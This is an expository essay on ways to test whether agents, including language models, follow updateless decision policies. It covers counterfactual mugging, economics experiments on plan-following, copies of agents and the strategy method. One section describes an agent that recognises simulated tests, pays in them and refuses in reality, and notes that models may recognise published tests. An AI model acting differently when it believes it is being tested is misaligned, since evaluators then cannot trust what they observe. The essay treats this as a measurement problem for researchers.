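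| Forgone prize | Updateless agent | Updating agent | Unconditional giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | refuses | refuses | pays |
| $150 | pays | refuses | pays |
| $10,000 | pays | refuses | pays |

Two trials, with prizes of $50 and $10,000, are enough to tell these three agents apart. The $150 trial checks for agents that pay only because a prize is very large.

If the predictor makes mistakes, the prize at which an updateless agent starts to pay also shows how reliable it thinks the predictor is. Rearranging the earlier threshold gives a minimum prize of c/(2p − 1) for a payment of c and a reliability of p. For a $100 payment, the minimum is $125 if the agent thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, and $500 if it thinks 60%. An agent that starts to pay at $200 behaves as though p were 75%, assuming it gives no weight to the possibility of beings like No-mega.

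The observer can also vary the coin. If heads has probability h and the predictor is perfect, an updateless agent pays only when the prize exceeds c(1 − h)/h. With a $150 prize, it pays if the coin is fair but refuses if heads has only a 30% chance, because the prize would then have to exceed about $233. Someone who responded only to the size of the prize would pay in both cases.

Varying the prize also helps distinguish updateless agents from updating ones when the deal is repeated. An updating agent that pays in the hope of later prizes has no reason to care about the one it just missed. If Omega forecasts each round's choice separately and the experimenter draws a new prize every round, an updateless agent's payments will depend on the current prize, while the updating agent's payments will not.

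The test will still misclassify some agents. An updating agent that had earlier committed to paying whenever the deal was good in advance would match the updateless column, and an updateless agent that didn't believe the offer would match the updating one.

### Machina's mother

Twenty years before Nesov's post, Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended choices that depend on branches already ruled out. Economists often place two conditions on people who make a series of choices. Consequentialism requires them to ignore branches that can no longer happen, and dynamic consistency requires them to carry out their earlier plans. People who maximise expected utility can satisfy both, but the conditions can conflict for the many people whose preferences about risk don't fit expected utility theory. Machina keeps dynamic consistency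 and gives up consequentialism. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* summarises his position as the view that later preferences depend on any risk the person has already borne.

Wakker (1997) retells his best-known example in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. Heads means Abigail gets it and tails means Benjamin does. The coin lands heads, and Benjamin asks for another toss. A minute ago the mother preferred a toss to choosing Abigail, but now she gives Abigail the treat. An observer who came in after the first toss might think she doesn't care about fairness. Her choice makes sense because of the tails branch, in which Benjamin would have had the treat. If tails would also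 have given it to Abigail, Benjamin would have had no chance, and his request would be much harder to refuse.

Changing what tails would have brought is like changing Omega's prize. But the mother faces no predictor, and she acts out of concern for the fairness of the whole procedure. So an agent whose payments vary with the forgone prize need not be updateless in Dai's sense. It may be less bothered by losing $100 after a fair chance at a fortune. An experimenter could test for this by having Omega award the prize on heads to everyone, whether or not they would have paid. Paying then gains nothing in either branch, so an updateless agent that cares only about money would refuse however large the prize is, while someone who values the lost chance for its own sake might still pay.

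Wakker's own argument raises a problem for observers who change the options between trials. In his example, chance determines which of two choices an agent faces:

- on one side, an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, or $40 for certain
- on the other side, an even chance of $100, or $40 for certain.

The agent gets nothing if it loses a gamble. Its attitude to risk follows a formula that psychologists fitted to human choices. Its best plan is to take the $112 gamble on the first side and the $100 gamble on the second, which has a value of 26.0. The next best plan is to take $40 on both sides, which has a value of 25.7.

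Suppose the agent arrives at the first side and takes the $112 gamble. To find out how it ranks the other two options, the observer removes that gamble and runs the trial again. The best plan is now to take $40 on both sides, so the agent takes the $40. But removing the gamble has changed what the agent would have done on the side nobody saw. If it had still intended to gamble on that side, it would have chosen the $100 gamble over the $40 on the first side, by 24.2 to 23.9. As Wakker points out, the observer may not even know that the other side exists. So an observer who changes the options in one situation can't assume the rest of the agent's policy has stayed the same.

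### Naive, sophisticated and resolute people

Economists have run experiments on whether people keep to their plans. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, yet prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. These preferences together violate expected utility theory, because the second choice is the same as the first with each chance of winning divided by four.

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, put these preferences into a two-step problem. At the first step, a person can accept a slightly improved version of the 25% chance of £30, or go on. Going on ends with nothing three times out of four. Otherwise, the person reaches a second step and chooses between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50. At the start, this person's favourite option is to go on and then gamble, which gives a 20% chance of £50 overall. At the second step, however,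 they prefer the certain £30.

A naive person goes on, intending to gamble, but then changes their mind and takes the £30. Overall, they have accepted a plain 25% chance of £30 after turning down a better version of it. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and accepts the improved version at the first step. A resolute person goes on and gambles as planned. Of the three, the resolute person is closest to an updateless agent, because they follow the plan that looked best before the chance event. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether people are psychologically capable of resolute choice.

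Sophisticated people are hard to study because they stop at the first step to avoid what they would do at the second, so an observer never sees that second choice. Hey and Lotito addressed this problem by collecting bids as well as choices. Fifty students at the University of York, in groups of five, bid against one another for the right to play each of 12 decision problems with prizes of up to £150. The winner of each auction paid the second-highest bid, which gave everyone a reason to bid what the problem was worth to them. A sophisticated person should bid less for the two-step problem than a naive or resolute person with the same preferences, because only the sophisticated person expects to stop early. Naive and resolute people should bid the same amount, since both expect to carry out their plan, but their choices at the second step should show which they are.

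Hey and Lotito concluded that most subjects were naive or resolute, with naive subjects slightly more common, and that very few were sophisticated. They built on a 1998 experiment by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, who gave similar problems to different groups of people, one problem to each group, and found that the groups behaved differently. Using separate groups prevents one problem from influencing the next, but it doesn't show which individuals would have chosen differently if given another problem.

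Human choices are also noisy. Hey and Lotito note that people who answer the same question twice give different answers about 25 to 35% of the time. If each person has a usual answer and departs from it at random, a rate of 30% means that each answer has about an 18% chance of differing from the usual one. That much noise would cause serious trouble for the test with varying prizes. Suppose that 50 people in a thousand are updateless, and that each of the others either usually pays or usually refuses, whatever the prize. After one trial with a large prize and one with a small prize, about 34 of the updateless people would show the updateless pattern, but so would about 140 of the others. With five trials at each prize, and each person classified by their majority answers, the pattern would appear in about 46 of the updateless people and 40 of the others. Repetition is best at reducing this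 kind of noise, provided that the trials do not themselves change people.

Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, collected more data from each subject. They gave each person in their Rome experiment 27 problems. In each problem, the subject divided €40 between Left and Right, chance selected one side, and the subject divided the money on that side between two further options. Chance then selected one of those options as the payoff. The experimenters paid each subject for one problem chosen at random. Hey and Panaccione also added a fourth type, the myopic person, who treats the first division as the last. Most subjects were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic.

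Naive people were the largest group in York and one of the smallest in Rome. The populations may have differed, but so did the tasks, so a person's type in one experiment may not be a permanent trait. The classification also depends on a model of preferences. Hey and Panaccione point out that one kind of expected utility maximiser divides money exactly in proportion to the probabilities, and so does someone who follows that simple rule without maximising anything. Given chances of 60% and 40%, both would split €40 into €24 and €16.

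Later experiments use unknown odds instead of known ones. According to *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019), people in such experiments commonly violate dynamic consistency. *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* rejects the hypothesis of Bayesian updating for more than half of its subjects and classifies those who depart from expected utility as resolute, naive or sophisticated.

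None of these problems includes a predictor. Hey and Lotito note that the types can differ only among people who violate expected utility theory. An updating agent that maximises expected money would carry out its original plan in all these problems, and would still refuse to pay Omega. A resolute subject shows that they can follow a plan they no longer like, which an updateless agent must also be able to do, but not that they would choose a plan to get a favourable prediction.

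A person who departs from an apparent plan may not have changed their mind. In *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, subjects most often chose an option that was fair before a draw, then switched to one that was fair given what they had learned of the result. For example, someone might give one household all the red lottery tickets and another all the blue ones, then share out the blue tickets equally on learning that the winning ticket is blue. Judged from the start, this gives the first household a 75% chance of winning instead of 50%. The researchers also tested whether subjects wanted to commit themselves and what they planned to do in each case. The results strongly favoured the view that the switch was consistent with what subjects had wanted all along, rather than a naive abandonment of a fair plan.

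## Can copies of the agent be run in the missing branches?

Repeated trials can change the agent. If the agent is a computer program, an observer can avoid this by saving its state just before Omega speaks and starting two copies from that state. One copy hears that the coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. Since the copies start out identical, the observer also doesn't have to assume that different agents respond alike.

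In counterfactual mugging, only the copy that hears "tails" has a decision to make. If the real coin lands heads, running that copy lets the observer see a response they could otherwise only infer from Omega's prize. Observers can also run copies in situations that the agent's policy prevents. In the transparent Newcomb problem, they can run a deterministic program once with a full box as input and once with an empty box. The two responses show which of the four possible policies the program has.

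### What the runs measure

A deterministic program needs only one run for each input. Language models usually choose each word or part of a word partly at random, so an observer can run a model several times on the same input to estimate how often it pays. If it pays in ten runs out of ten, the observer can be 95% confident only that it refuses less than about 26% of the time.

Measuring how often an agent responds a certain way in each of two branches also doesn't show how likely it is that it would respond that way in both. Suppose a model faces the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and the model pays in 70% of heads runs and 60% of tails runs. It might draw a random number between 0 and 1, then pay on heads if the number is below 0.7 and on tails if it is below 0.6. The chance that a draw would lead it to pay on both sides is then 60%.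 If it instead pays on tails when the number is above 0.4, the frequencies stay the same, but the chance of paying on both sides is 30%.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find out what a given run would have produced if the model had been changed. It treats the model as adding a random number to the score of each possible next word and picking the word with the highest total, which gives the same frequencies as ordinary sampling. Reusing those random numbers after the change gives the counterfactual text. An observer could also reuse them after changing "heads" to "tails" in the input. But other ways of adding randomness give the same frequencies and can give different counterfactual text, so the result depends on the model really working this way, or on the observer accepting it as a convention.

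If Omega bases its forecast on a fresh run of the agent, the agent's expected winnings can be calculated from how often it pays on tails. A model that pays 70% of the time on tails receives the prize on 70% of heads, so its policy is worth 0.7 × $4,950, or $3,465.

### Descriptions and situations

In a typical test, a copy of the agent is given a story about $100 that no one will actually pay. The copy may treat the story as a puzzle or as fiction, and answer differently from how it would act with access to a real account. This is less of a problem for software that receives all its information as text. If a purchasing program gets its payment requests as messages, an observer can give a copy the exact text of a genuine request, along with everything the program knew at the time.

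Paraphrases are riskier, because models can respond differently to two descriptions that mean the same thing. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told language models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, then had them play the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers restated each similarity score as a difference score, so that 80% "similar" became 20% "different", Google's Gemma 4 31B stopped cooperating except at 0% different. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had cooperated at some similarity scores, always defected. The choices of two other models hardly changed.

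The researchers had rewritten the prompt several times. Their first version told the model only that it was "X% similar" to its opponent. Across runs, the model interpreted this as a general resemblance, the chance that the two answers would be correlated, or the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. These readings can justify different choices. A test of counterfactual mugging would also need several wordings, because paying under only one of them would reveal little about the model's policy.

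### When a copy recognises the test

An agent that can tell a simulation from reality does best to pay in the simulation and refuse in reality. It then collects $10,000 on heads and loses nothing on tails, for an average of $5,000 instead of $4,950. An observer who tests simulated copies of this agent will only see them pay.

Even partial recognition can badly distort the results. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and always pays in those. If it pays in 90% of all tests, it pays in only half of the ones it doesn't recognise, and that 50% rate better predicts how it would act in a real encounter.

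Published tests are especially easy to recognise. Kundu and colleagues gave models similarity scores based on random noise, and they warn that publicising such manipulations may make future tests less valid once models become familiar with them. Counterfactual mugging has been on the web since 2009, so a model trained on web text may recognise the name Omega and repeat advice from a forum thread.

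If a test replays a genuine request with exactly the same input as the real encounter, the agent can't tell that it is being tested. But then it can't recognise a real encounter either, so it has to consider that it might be a copy whenever Omega asks for money.

### The agent might be the simulation

Suppose Omega makes its forecast by running one simulation of the agent, and only when the coin lands heads. It tells the simulation that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If the simulation pays, Omega gives the original agent $10,000.

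An agent that hears the request is therefore either the original on tails or the simulation on heads. Exactly one of them hears it in each branch, so even odds are reasonable, and the request is no longer evidence that the coin landed tails. If the agent cares about the original's money, an updating agent values paying at

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

which is the updateless figure. The updating agent follows its usual rule throughout, but heads is still a live possibility, so the prize stays in the calculation.

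This makes the simulation much less useful to the observer. It shows whether the agent would pay, but it also gives updating agents a reason to pay, so a payment no longer distinguishes them from updateless ones. If the agent assigns probability h to being the simulation, paying is better whenever 10,000h is more than 100(1 − h), which is true once h is above about 1%.

Copies that an observer runs only out of curiosity don't have this effect. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of 100 instances: 98 tests that Omega never looks at, Omega's one simulation, and the original. Paying is worth $99 to it. If a 99th test replaced Omega's simulation, paying would be worth −$1. The tests only lower the stakes, unless the agent thinks that somebody will reward it for its test results.

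Neal applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. The participant is equally likely to be the original, whose choice gains or loses $1,000, or the simulation, whose choice determines whether the original gets $1,000,000. Causal decision theory then favours taking one box by $499,500. Evidential decision theory also favours one box, by $999,000 times the predictor's reliability, because it counts one instance's choice as evidence of the other's.

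### More than one simulation

The odds of being a simulation depend on how many simulations Omega runs, and philosophers disagree about how to assign those odds. They usually discuss this through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Halfers give each side of the coin a probability of one half, then divide that probability among the wakings on that side. Thirders give every possible waking equal weight, so the side with more wakings becomes more likely.

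Suppose Omega runs several simulations on heads and picks one at random to decide the prize. An updating agent that cares about the original's money gets these results:

| Simulations on heads | Thirder's chance of being a simulation | Value of paying to a thirder | Value of paying to a halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| 9 | 90% | $990 | $506 |
| 99 | 99% | $99 | $0.51 |
| 199 | 99.5% | $49.50 | −$24.87 |

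The thirder always pays. With more simulations, each one is less likely to decide the prize, so the value per instance falls, but multiplying it by the average number of instances gives $4,950 in every row. The halfer refuses once there are more than 100 simulations, although a policy of paying is worth as much as before. An observer could therefore distinguish updateless agents from halfers, but not from thirders, by having Omega run 199 simulations and tell the agent so.

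The agent must also credit each simulation with only its share of the prize. Suppose Omega asks for $101, offers a prize of $100 and runs two simulations on heads. A thirder that credits each simulation with the whole prize values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101, or $33, although a policy of paying loses 50 cents per play on average. If it credits each simulation with half the prize, it values paying at −$0.33 and refuses.

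Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far this agreement extends in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* They build on a 1997 result by Piccione and Rubinstein, which covers cases where the only others whose acts depend on the agent's policy are exact copies of the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that in these cases the policy that was best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal decision theorist with thirder beliefs, meaning that the agent would see no benefit in departing from it. Other policies may be ratifiable too.

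Neal's example of a majority vote shows how an updating agent could settle on a worse policy. A predictor runs three simulations of a Newcomb participant and predicts whatever at least two of them choose. The best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which beats always taking one box by eight cents. But a participant who is certain that every other instance will take both boxes expects its own choice not to affect the prediction. By Neal's formula, taking both boxes is then better by $250, so the participant has no reason to switch, though it ends up with $1,000 instead of about a million. An updateless agent would avoid this outcome because it evaluates the policy for all the instances together.

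### Agents that care only about themselves

A simulation that Omega will switch off after it answers can't spend the prize. If the agent cares only about the instance making the choice, paying gains it nothing if it is the simulation and loses it $100 if it is the original, so an updating agent refuses. An updateless agent pays because it judges the policy from before the toss, when it could still win the prize on heads. An observer who was sure that the agent was selfish in this way could therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart again.

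An updating agent that thinks it equally likely to be the original or the simulation pays if it values the original's money at more than 1% of its own, so it would have to be extremely selfish to refuse. Neal doubts that complete indifference is coherent. He argues that the agent changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-perfect duplicate would have no reason to care about their own future self. A critic could answer that people care about their future selves because they will become them, whereas the simulation will never become the original. That seems a reasonable ground for caring less about the original, but hardly for caring less than 1% as much.

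The question barely arises for a program that manages a client's money, because it has the same aim in every run, which is to increase the client's balance.

People also dispute whether an agent could be a simulation at all. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who rejects this can conclude from their own consciousness that they are the original. Neal notes that an AI participant would be far easier to duplicate exactly than a human, but says it isn't clear that the right decision would be the same for both. He also asks whether two identical runs amount to two conscious beings or one, and raises the same question about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors.

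### Predictors that do not simulate

Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor forecasts people's choices with 80% accuracy from records such as library loans or bowling scores. Because the predictor uses these records instead of simulating people, nobody in the town has to wonder whether they are a simulation. Neal concludes that causal decision theorists should take both boxes there, as they do in the standard problem.

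A predictor of this kind would help an observer of counterfactual mugging. At 80% reliability, a policy of paying is worth $3,950 on average and refusing is worth $1,000, so an updateless agent still pays. An updating agent that understands the method knows it is the original and refuses. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of humans would require simulating their thoughts, but the observer doesn't need that much accuracy. However, the observer must convince the agent that the forecast came from records of other agents, not from the copies the observer is running.

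Some updating agents might pay anyway. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does, including a prediction in somebody else's mind. They show how to treat a predictor with 75% accuracy in Newcomb's problem as one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. A halfer then assigns a 1/4 chance to being a simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Causal decision theory recommends that both take one box, with an expected gain over taking two of about $249,000 for the halfer and $333,000 for the thirder.

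Cooper and colleagues extend this method to predictors that respond to the agent's policy in more complicated ways, as long as small changes in the policy change the prediction only slightly. An Omega that rewarded agents certain to pay but gave nothing to an agent that would pay 99.9% of the time would break this condition. They find that in some such cases, no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will always lead a causal decision theorist to the best policy. But an agent that identifies with an ordinary statistical forecast could pay and look updateless, even though nobody had simulated it.

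### Language models with similar partners

Kundu and colleagues published their experiments in August 2026. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers gave nine models similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten responses from each model at each score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

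| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | changes sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | rises gradually from never to always |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score, with a slow rise |

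The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. In many of their written explanations, they treated the score s as the chance that the partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s points and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. When the researchers raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 points, which lowers this threshold to 20%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once the score reached 10% to 30%. This is good evidence that they were responding to the payoffs as well as to the word "similar".

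The controls were less reassuring, because Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another control, the researchers told the models that the score had been computed from random die rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated such scores as noise, and even then DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67% when the score was 100%.

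Results also varied across the other four games. In a three-player game about contributing to a common pool, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, at scores of 60% or higher. The researchers chose the models partly to keep costs down, so larger models might behave differently.

### A partner who acts is not a missing branch

In these games, both players act, and the partner's choice affects the points a model actually receives. A model can therefore cooperate without giving any weight to a branch it knows did not happen. An updating agent that follows evidential decision theory will cooperate with an exact copy, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that it will get 2 points instead of 1. The same agent still refuses Omega after seeing tails. In their list of decision problems, MacDermott and colleagues use the transparent Newcomb problem to ask how an agent should update on what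 it sees, and they list the prisoner's dilemma between twins separately.

An observer who runs copies of the agent in both branches could mistake an ordinary prisoner's dilemma for the counterfactual one. Suppose the observer tells one copy "heads" and another "tails", asks each for $100, and gives each $10,000 if the other pays. Both branches now happen, so the copies are playing an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with each other. To preserve the original problem, the observer has to toss a real coin, let money change hands only in the branch that comes up, and make sure the agent knows this.

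Searches of research preprints turned up no experiment that put language models through both sides of counterfactual mugging or of the transparent Newcomb problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a counterfactual mugging test in which the tester tells the model that training will select only models that give a low-scoring answer to a particular question, and then asks that question. The test has no coin and no branch that has already failed to happen, so a model might give the low-scoring answer because it expected to be selected for doing so.

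A closer test would describe a real coin that has landed tails and an 80% reliable forecast made from other models' records, and would set the forgone prize at either $50 or $10,000, as before. At that reliability, an updateless agent pays $100 only if the prize is more than about $167. With three wordings and 60 runs for each combination of wording and prize, the test would take 360 runs, which is a small number for a language model. Paying only for the larger prize would still be evidence of an updateless policy only if the model believed the coin and the money were real.

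## Does asking for the policy in advance reveal it?

An observer who can't rerun the agent can ask it in advance what it would do in each situation. Experimental economists have collected such answers since Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967.

### The strategy method

In an ordinary experiment, people decide only if their turn comes. In the strategy method, everyone states in advance what they will do in every situation that may arise. The experimenter then carries out the choices for the situations that do arise and pays people accordingly. The choices are binding, and nobody knows when making them which will count, so a careless one could cost money.

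Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, explain that Selten's own procedure was longer than the one most economists use now. His subjects first played the game in the ordinary way until they understood it. They then wrote out complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Most economists now skip these stages and just ask subjects for a choice in each situation.

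The strategy method can produce far more data than ordinary play. Brandts and Charness describe a game in which the first player could either end the game, with 550 points for each player, or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only five of 66 first players let the second player choose, so ordinary play would have shown the choices of only five second players. The strategy method showed the choices of all 66.

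In the transparent Newcomb problem, an observer would need to ask only two questions, one about a full box and one about an empty box. The agent would answer both, even if its policy prevented one of those situations from ever arising.

### Do people answer as they would act?

According to standard game theory, people should make the same choices under the strategy method as in ordinary play. The economist Alvin Roth pointed out that their choices might differ, because people who submit a whole strategy have to think about every situation, whereas in ordinary play they can concentrate on those that arise. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a difference, and nine had mixed results.

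The differences were most consistent for punishment. Five studies measured how often people punished others or rejected their offers, and all five found higher rates in ordinary play. In one game where punishment was cheap, 42% of people punished a selfish move they had just seen, but nobody did so when answering in advance. Anger might explain this, although Brandts and Charness found no clear sign that the methods differ more in games that involve emotions. They also found that all four clear differences came from experiments that asked for no more than two conditional choices, and counterfactual mugging asks for only one.

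Later experiments differ on the direction of the effect. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their online experiment with 156 people, responders accepted offers of a given size about 22 percentage points less often when answering in advance than in ordinary play. They therefore punished proposers more when answering in advance, the opposite of the earlier pattern. They could not have been trying to influence the offers, because the proposers did not know which method the responders were using.

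Chen and Schonger argue that the two methods are equivalent only in terms of money. They can produce different choices if what a person decides in one situation affects how much they value the outcome in another. A responder might, for instance, take pride in having ruled out all insulting offers, even if the actual offer is generous. Counterfactual mugging has a similar structure, except that the response to tails affects how much money the agent gets on heads.

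*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (*Games and Economic Behavior*, March 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with over 8,000 online participants. The strategy method did not appear to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. With results this varied, an observer can't assume that answers given in advance err in a particular direction.

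The evidence from repeated games is more reassuring. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, cite studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people chose complete strategies in roughly the proportions that economists had inferred from round-by-round play. In their own experiment, 394 students chose from ten strategies and also reported what they expected others to choose. Gill and Rosokha needed these beliefs because one person may choose to defect in every round expecting opponents to pick strategies at random, while another makes the same choice expecting them always to defect.

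### The centipede experiment

Answers can also depend on how the experimenter lists the options. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Whoever stops gets the larger of two payoffs. Passing makes the larger payoff grow but gives the other player the chance to take it. In the versions tested, each player had up to three turns, and under standard theory the first player should stop immediately.

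The researchers had 192 people play six versions of the game under three methods:

- ordinary play, in which people chose only when their turn came
- the full strategy method, in which they chose "stop" or "pass" in advance for all three of their turns
- the reduced strategy method, in which they chose one of four plans: to stop at their first, second or third turn, or never to stop.

Under the full method, people who plan to stop at their first turn must also say what they would do at their third, which their own plan prevents them from reaching. The reduced method omits that question. The same people made 3,456 choices under the full method and 2,160 in ordinary play.

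The average game ended at stage 4.00 under the reduced method and at stage 3.86 under each of the other two, counting a game that nobody stopped as ending at stage seven. The difference was small but statistically significant. Ordinary play and the full method differed significantly in only one of the six games, which ended later under the full method.

Hu and colleagues explain the main result with a theory in which people reason to different depths, and each believes everyone else reasons less deeply. The least sophisticated players choose at random, so they stop at their first turn half the time if they choose between stopping and passing at each turn, but only a quarter of the time if they choose from a menu of four plans. More sophisticated players expect such opponents to keep passing, so they pass for longer too. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the main differences,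 but not which games would show the largest ones. It fitted better once the researchers assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the better option.

An observer of the transparent Newcomb problem could run into the same trouble by shortening the questionnaire. If the predictor never errs, an agent that would leave the $1,000 beside a full box always sees a full box, so its response to an empty one doesn't affect what happens. Merging the two policies that leave the $1,000 beside a full box reduces four options to three. Someone choosing at random would then choose to leave it there a third of the time instead of half. The observer would also no longer learn how such an agent would respond to an empty box, which is already the harder response to observe.

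### Bets on situations that never arise

If someone is certain that a situation will not arise, they lose nothing by answering carelessly about it. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, shows how serious this problem is and proposes a solution. In his main example, Ann can stay out of a game, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or enter it. If she enters, they each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice:

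| | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses B | Ann 3, Bob 1 | 0 each |
| Ann chooses S | 0 each | Ann 1, Bob 3 |

Suppose Ann expects Bob to choose S, so she stays out. Bob expects her to stay out, but believes she would choose S if she entered.

Economists often measure beliefs by offering bets, but ordinary bets don't work here. If Bob bets on what Ann would choose after entering, the bet is void when she stays out. He is certain that she will stay out, so every such bet seems equally worthless to him. Game theorists usually assume sequential rationality, which requires a player's strategy to be best, by the player's own beliefs, in every situation the strategy allows. Bob can choose any bet and still meet this standard at the moment he bets. Ann has no reason to take a bet on Bob's choice seriously either, because by staying out she ensures that nobody will see his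 choice.

The experimenter could force Ann to enter occasionally, but that might change the beliefs in question. When Ann enters voluntarily, she gives up a guaranteed 2, so Bob may infer that she is hoping for 3 and will choose B. He can't infer this if she was forced to enter.

Siniscalchi instead proposes the following procedure:

1. Each player reports the strategy they intend to follow and chooses between a bet on the other's strategy and a fixed payment.
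2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player plays the original game against the experimenter, who follows the other player's reported strategy.
3. The chosen player receives one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3: the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, or a small bonus if their play was consistent with their report.

Players can depart from their reports and lose only the bonus, whereas in the usual strategy method the reports bind them. The experimenter uses the reports to settle the bets, so Ann's bet on Bob's choice can now pay out even if she stays out.

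This still isn't enough under sequential rationality. Bob is certain that his turn won't come, and he gets the bonus as long as his play doesn't contradict his report, so he could report B as easily as S. His bet on Ann is also void if she reports that she will stay out.

Siniscalchi therefore introduces a stricter standard, structural rationality. A structurally rational player treats every situation in which they might have to move as possible, however unlikely. Formally, there must be a sequence of probability distributions p₁, p₂, … that give each of these situations a positive probability and come ever closer to the player's actual beliefs, including the beliefs they would hold in each situation. The player's strategy s must satisfy

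U(s, pₖ) ≥ U(t, pₖ)

for every alternative strategy t and every k, where U is the expected payoff judged from the start of the game.

Suppose Bob assigns a tiny probability δ to Ann entering. A bet that pays 1 if she enters and chooses S is worth about δ to him, since he is sure she would choose S if she entered. A fixed payment of 0.5, made only if she enters, is worth 0.5δ. Both are worth nothing when δ is zero, but the bet is worth more for any positive δ. Bob also has a reason to report S, because if Ann surprised him by entering, he would choose S and want the bonus.

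If Bob prefers the bet to a fixed payment of p, he thinks the probability that Ann would choose S after entering is at least p, and if he prefers the payment, he thinks it is at most p. An experimenter can measure his belief as precisely as they like by varying p. Siniscalchi proves that this works for beliefs about every situation, reached or not, provided that players are structurally rational and expect others' reports to match how those others would play the original game. Under these conditions, the reports are also consistent with how the players would act.

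### When the predictor responds to the policy

Siniscalchi's proof concerns games with strategic independence, which means that a player can change what they would do from some situation onwards without affecting their payoff when that situation does not arise. Counterfactual mugging lacks this property, because an agent that switches from paying to refusing on tails no longer receives $10,000 on heads.

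Without strategic independence, a plan that is best from the start may not be best later. Siniscalchi shows that in his games, a structurally rational strategy, which the player judges from the start, is also best in every situation it allows. In counterfactual mugging, the best plan from the start is to pay, but after tails an updating agent does better by refusing. Siniscalchi's result doesn't establish whether the agent would report that it would pay or refuse.

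One could restore strategic independence by treating Omega as another player who has already made a forecast. The agent's response to tails then doesn't affect its payoff on heads. But the best plan is then to refuse, since paying costs $50 on average and gains nothing. Alternatively, one could treat the policy as a move that the agent makes first and Omega observes. Paying is then the best plan, but the agent must be unable to change the policy afterwards.

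Side bets could still measure someone else's belief about the agent. If Omega took part in Siniscalchi's procedure, its bets would reveal how likely it thought the agent was to pay. An observer who could not see Omega's forecast could use those bets to infer the agent's policy, but the inference would be only as reliable as Omega's forecasts.

### How a binding answer can create a policy

Suppose an observer uses the strategy method on counterfactual mugging and asks, before Omega makes its forecast, what the agent will do on tails. An updating agent does not yet know how the coin will land, so a binding promise to pay has an expected value of $4,950, and the agent makes it. Without the question, it would have refused to pay after seeing tails.

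LessWrong's reference entry on *Counterfactual Mugging* reports general agreement that an agent should commit to paying if it can do so in advance. People disagree only about what an agent should do if it has made no commitment. Asking the agent early enough for a binding answer therefore moves it from the disputed case to the agreed one. Its answer correctly predicts that it will pay, but it will pay because the question led it to commit.

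The same thing happens in the transparent Newcomb problem. If the agent has to choose a binding policy before the predictor acts, both updating and updateless agents will choose the most valuable of the four policies: leave the $1,000 if the large box is full, and take both boxes if it is empty.

If the two kinds of agent have to bind themselves before the forecast, both promise to pay once the prize exceeds $100. Varying the forgone prize therefore doesn't distinguish them, although it does when they have made no promise.

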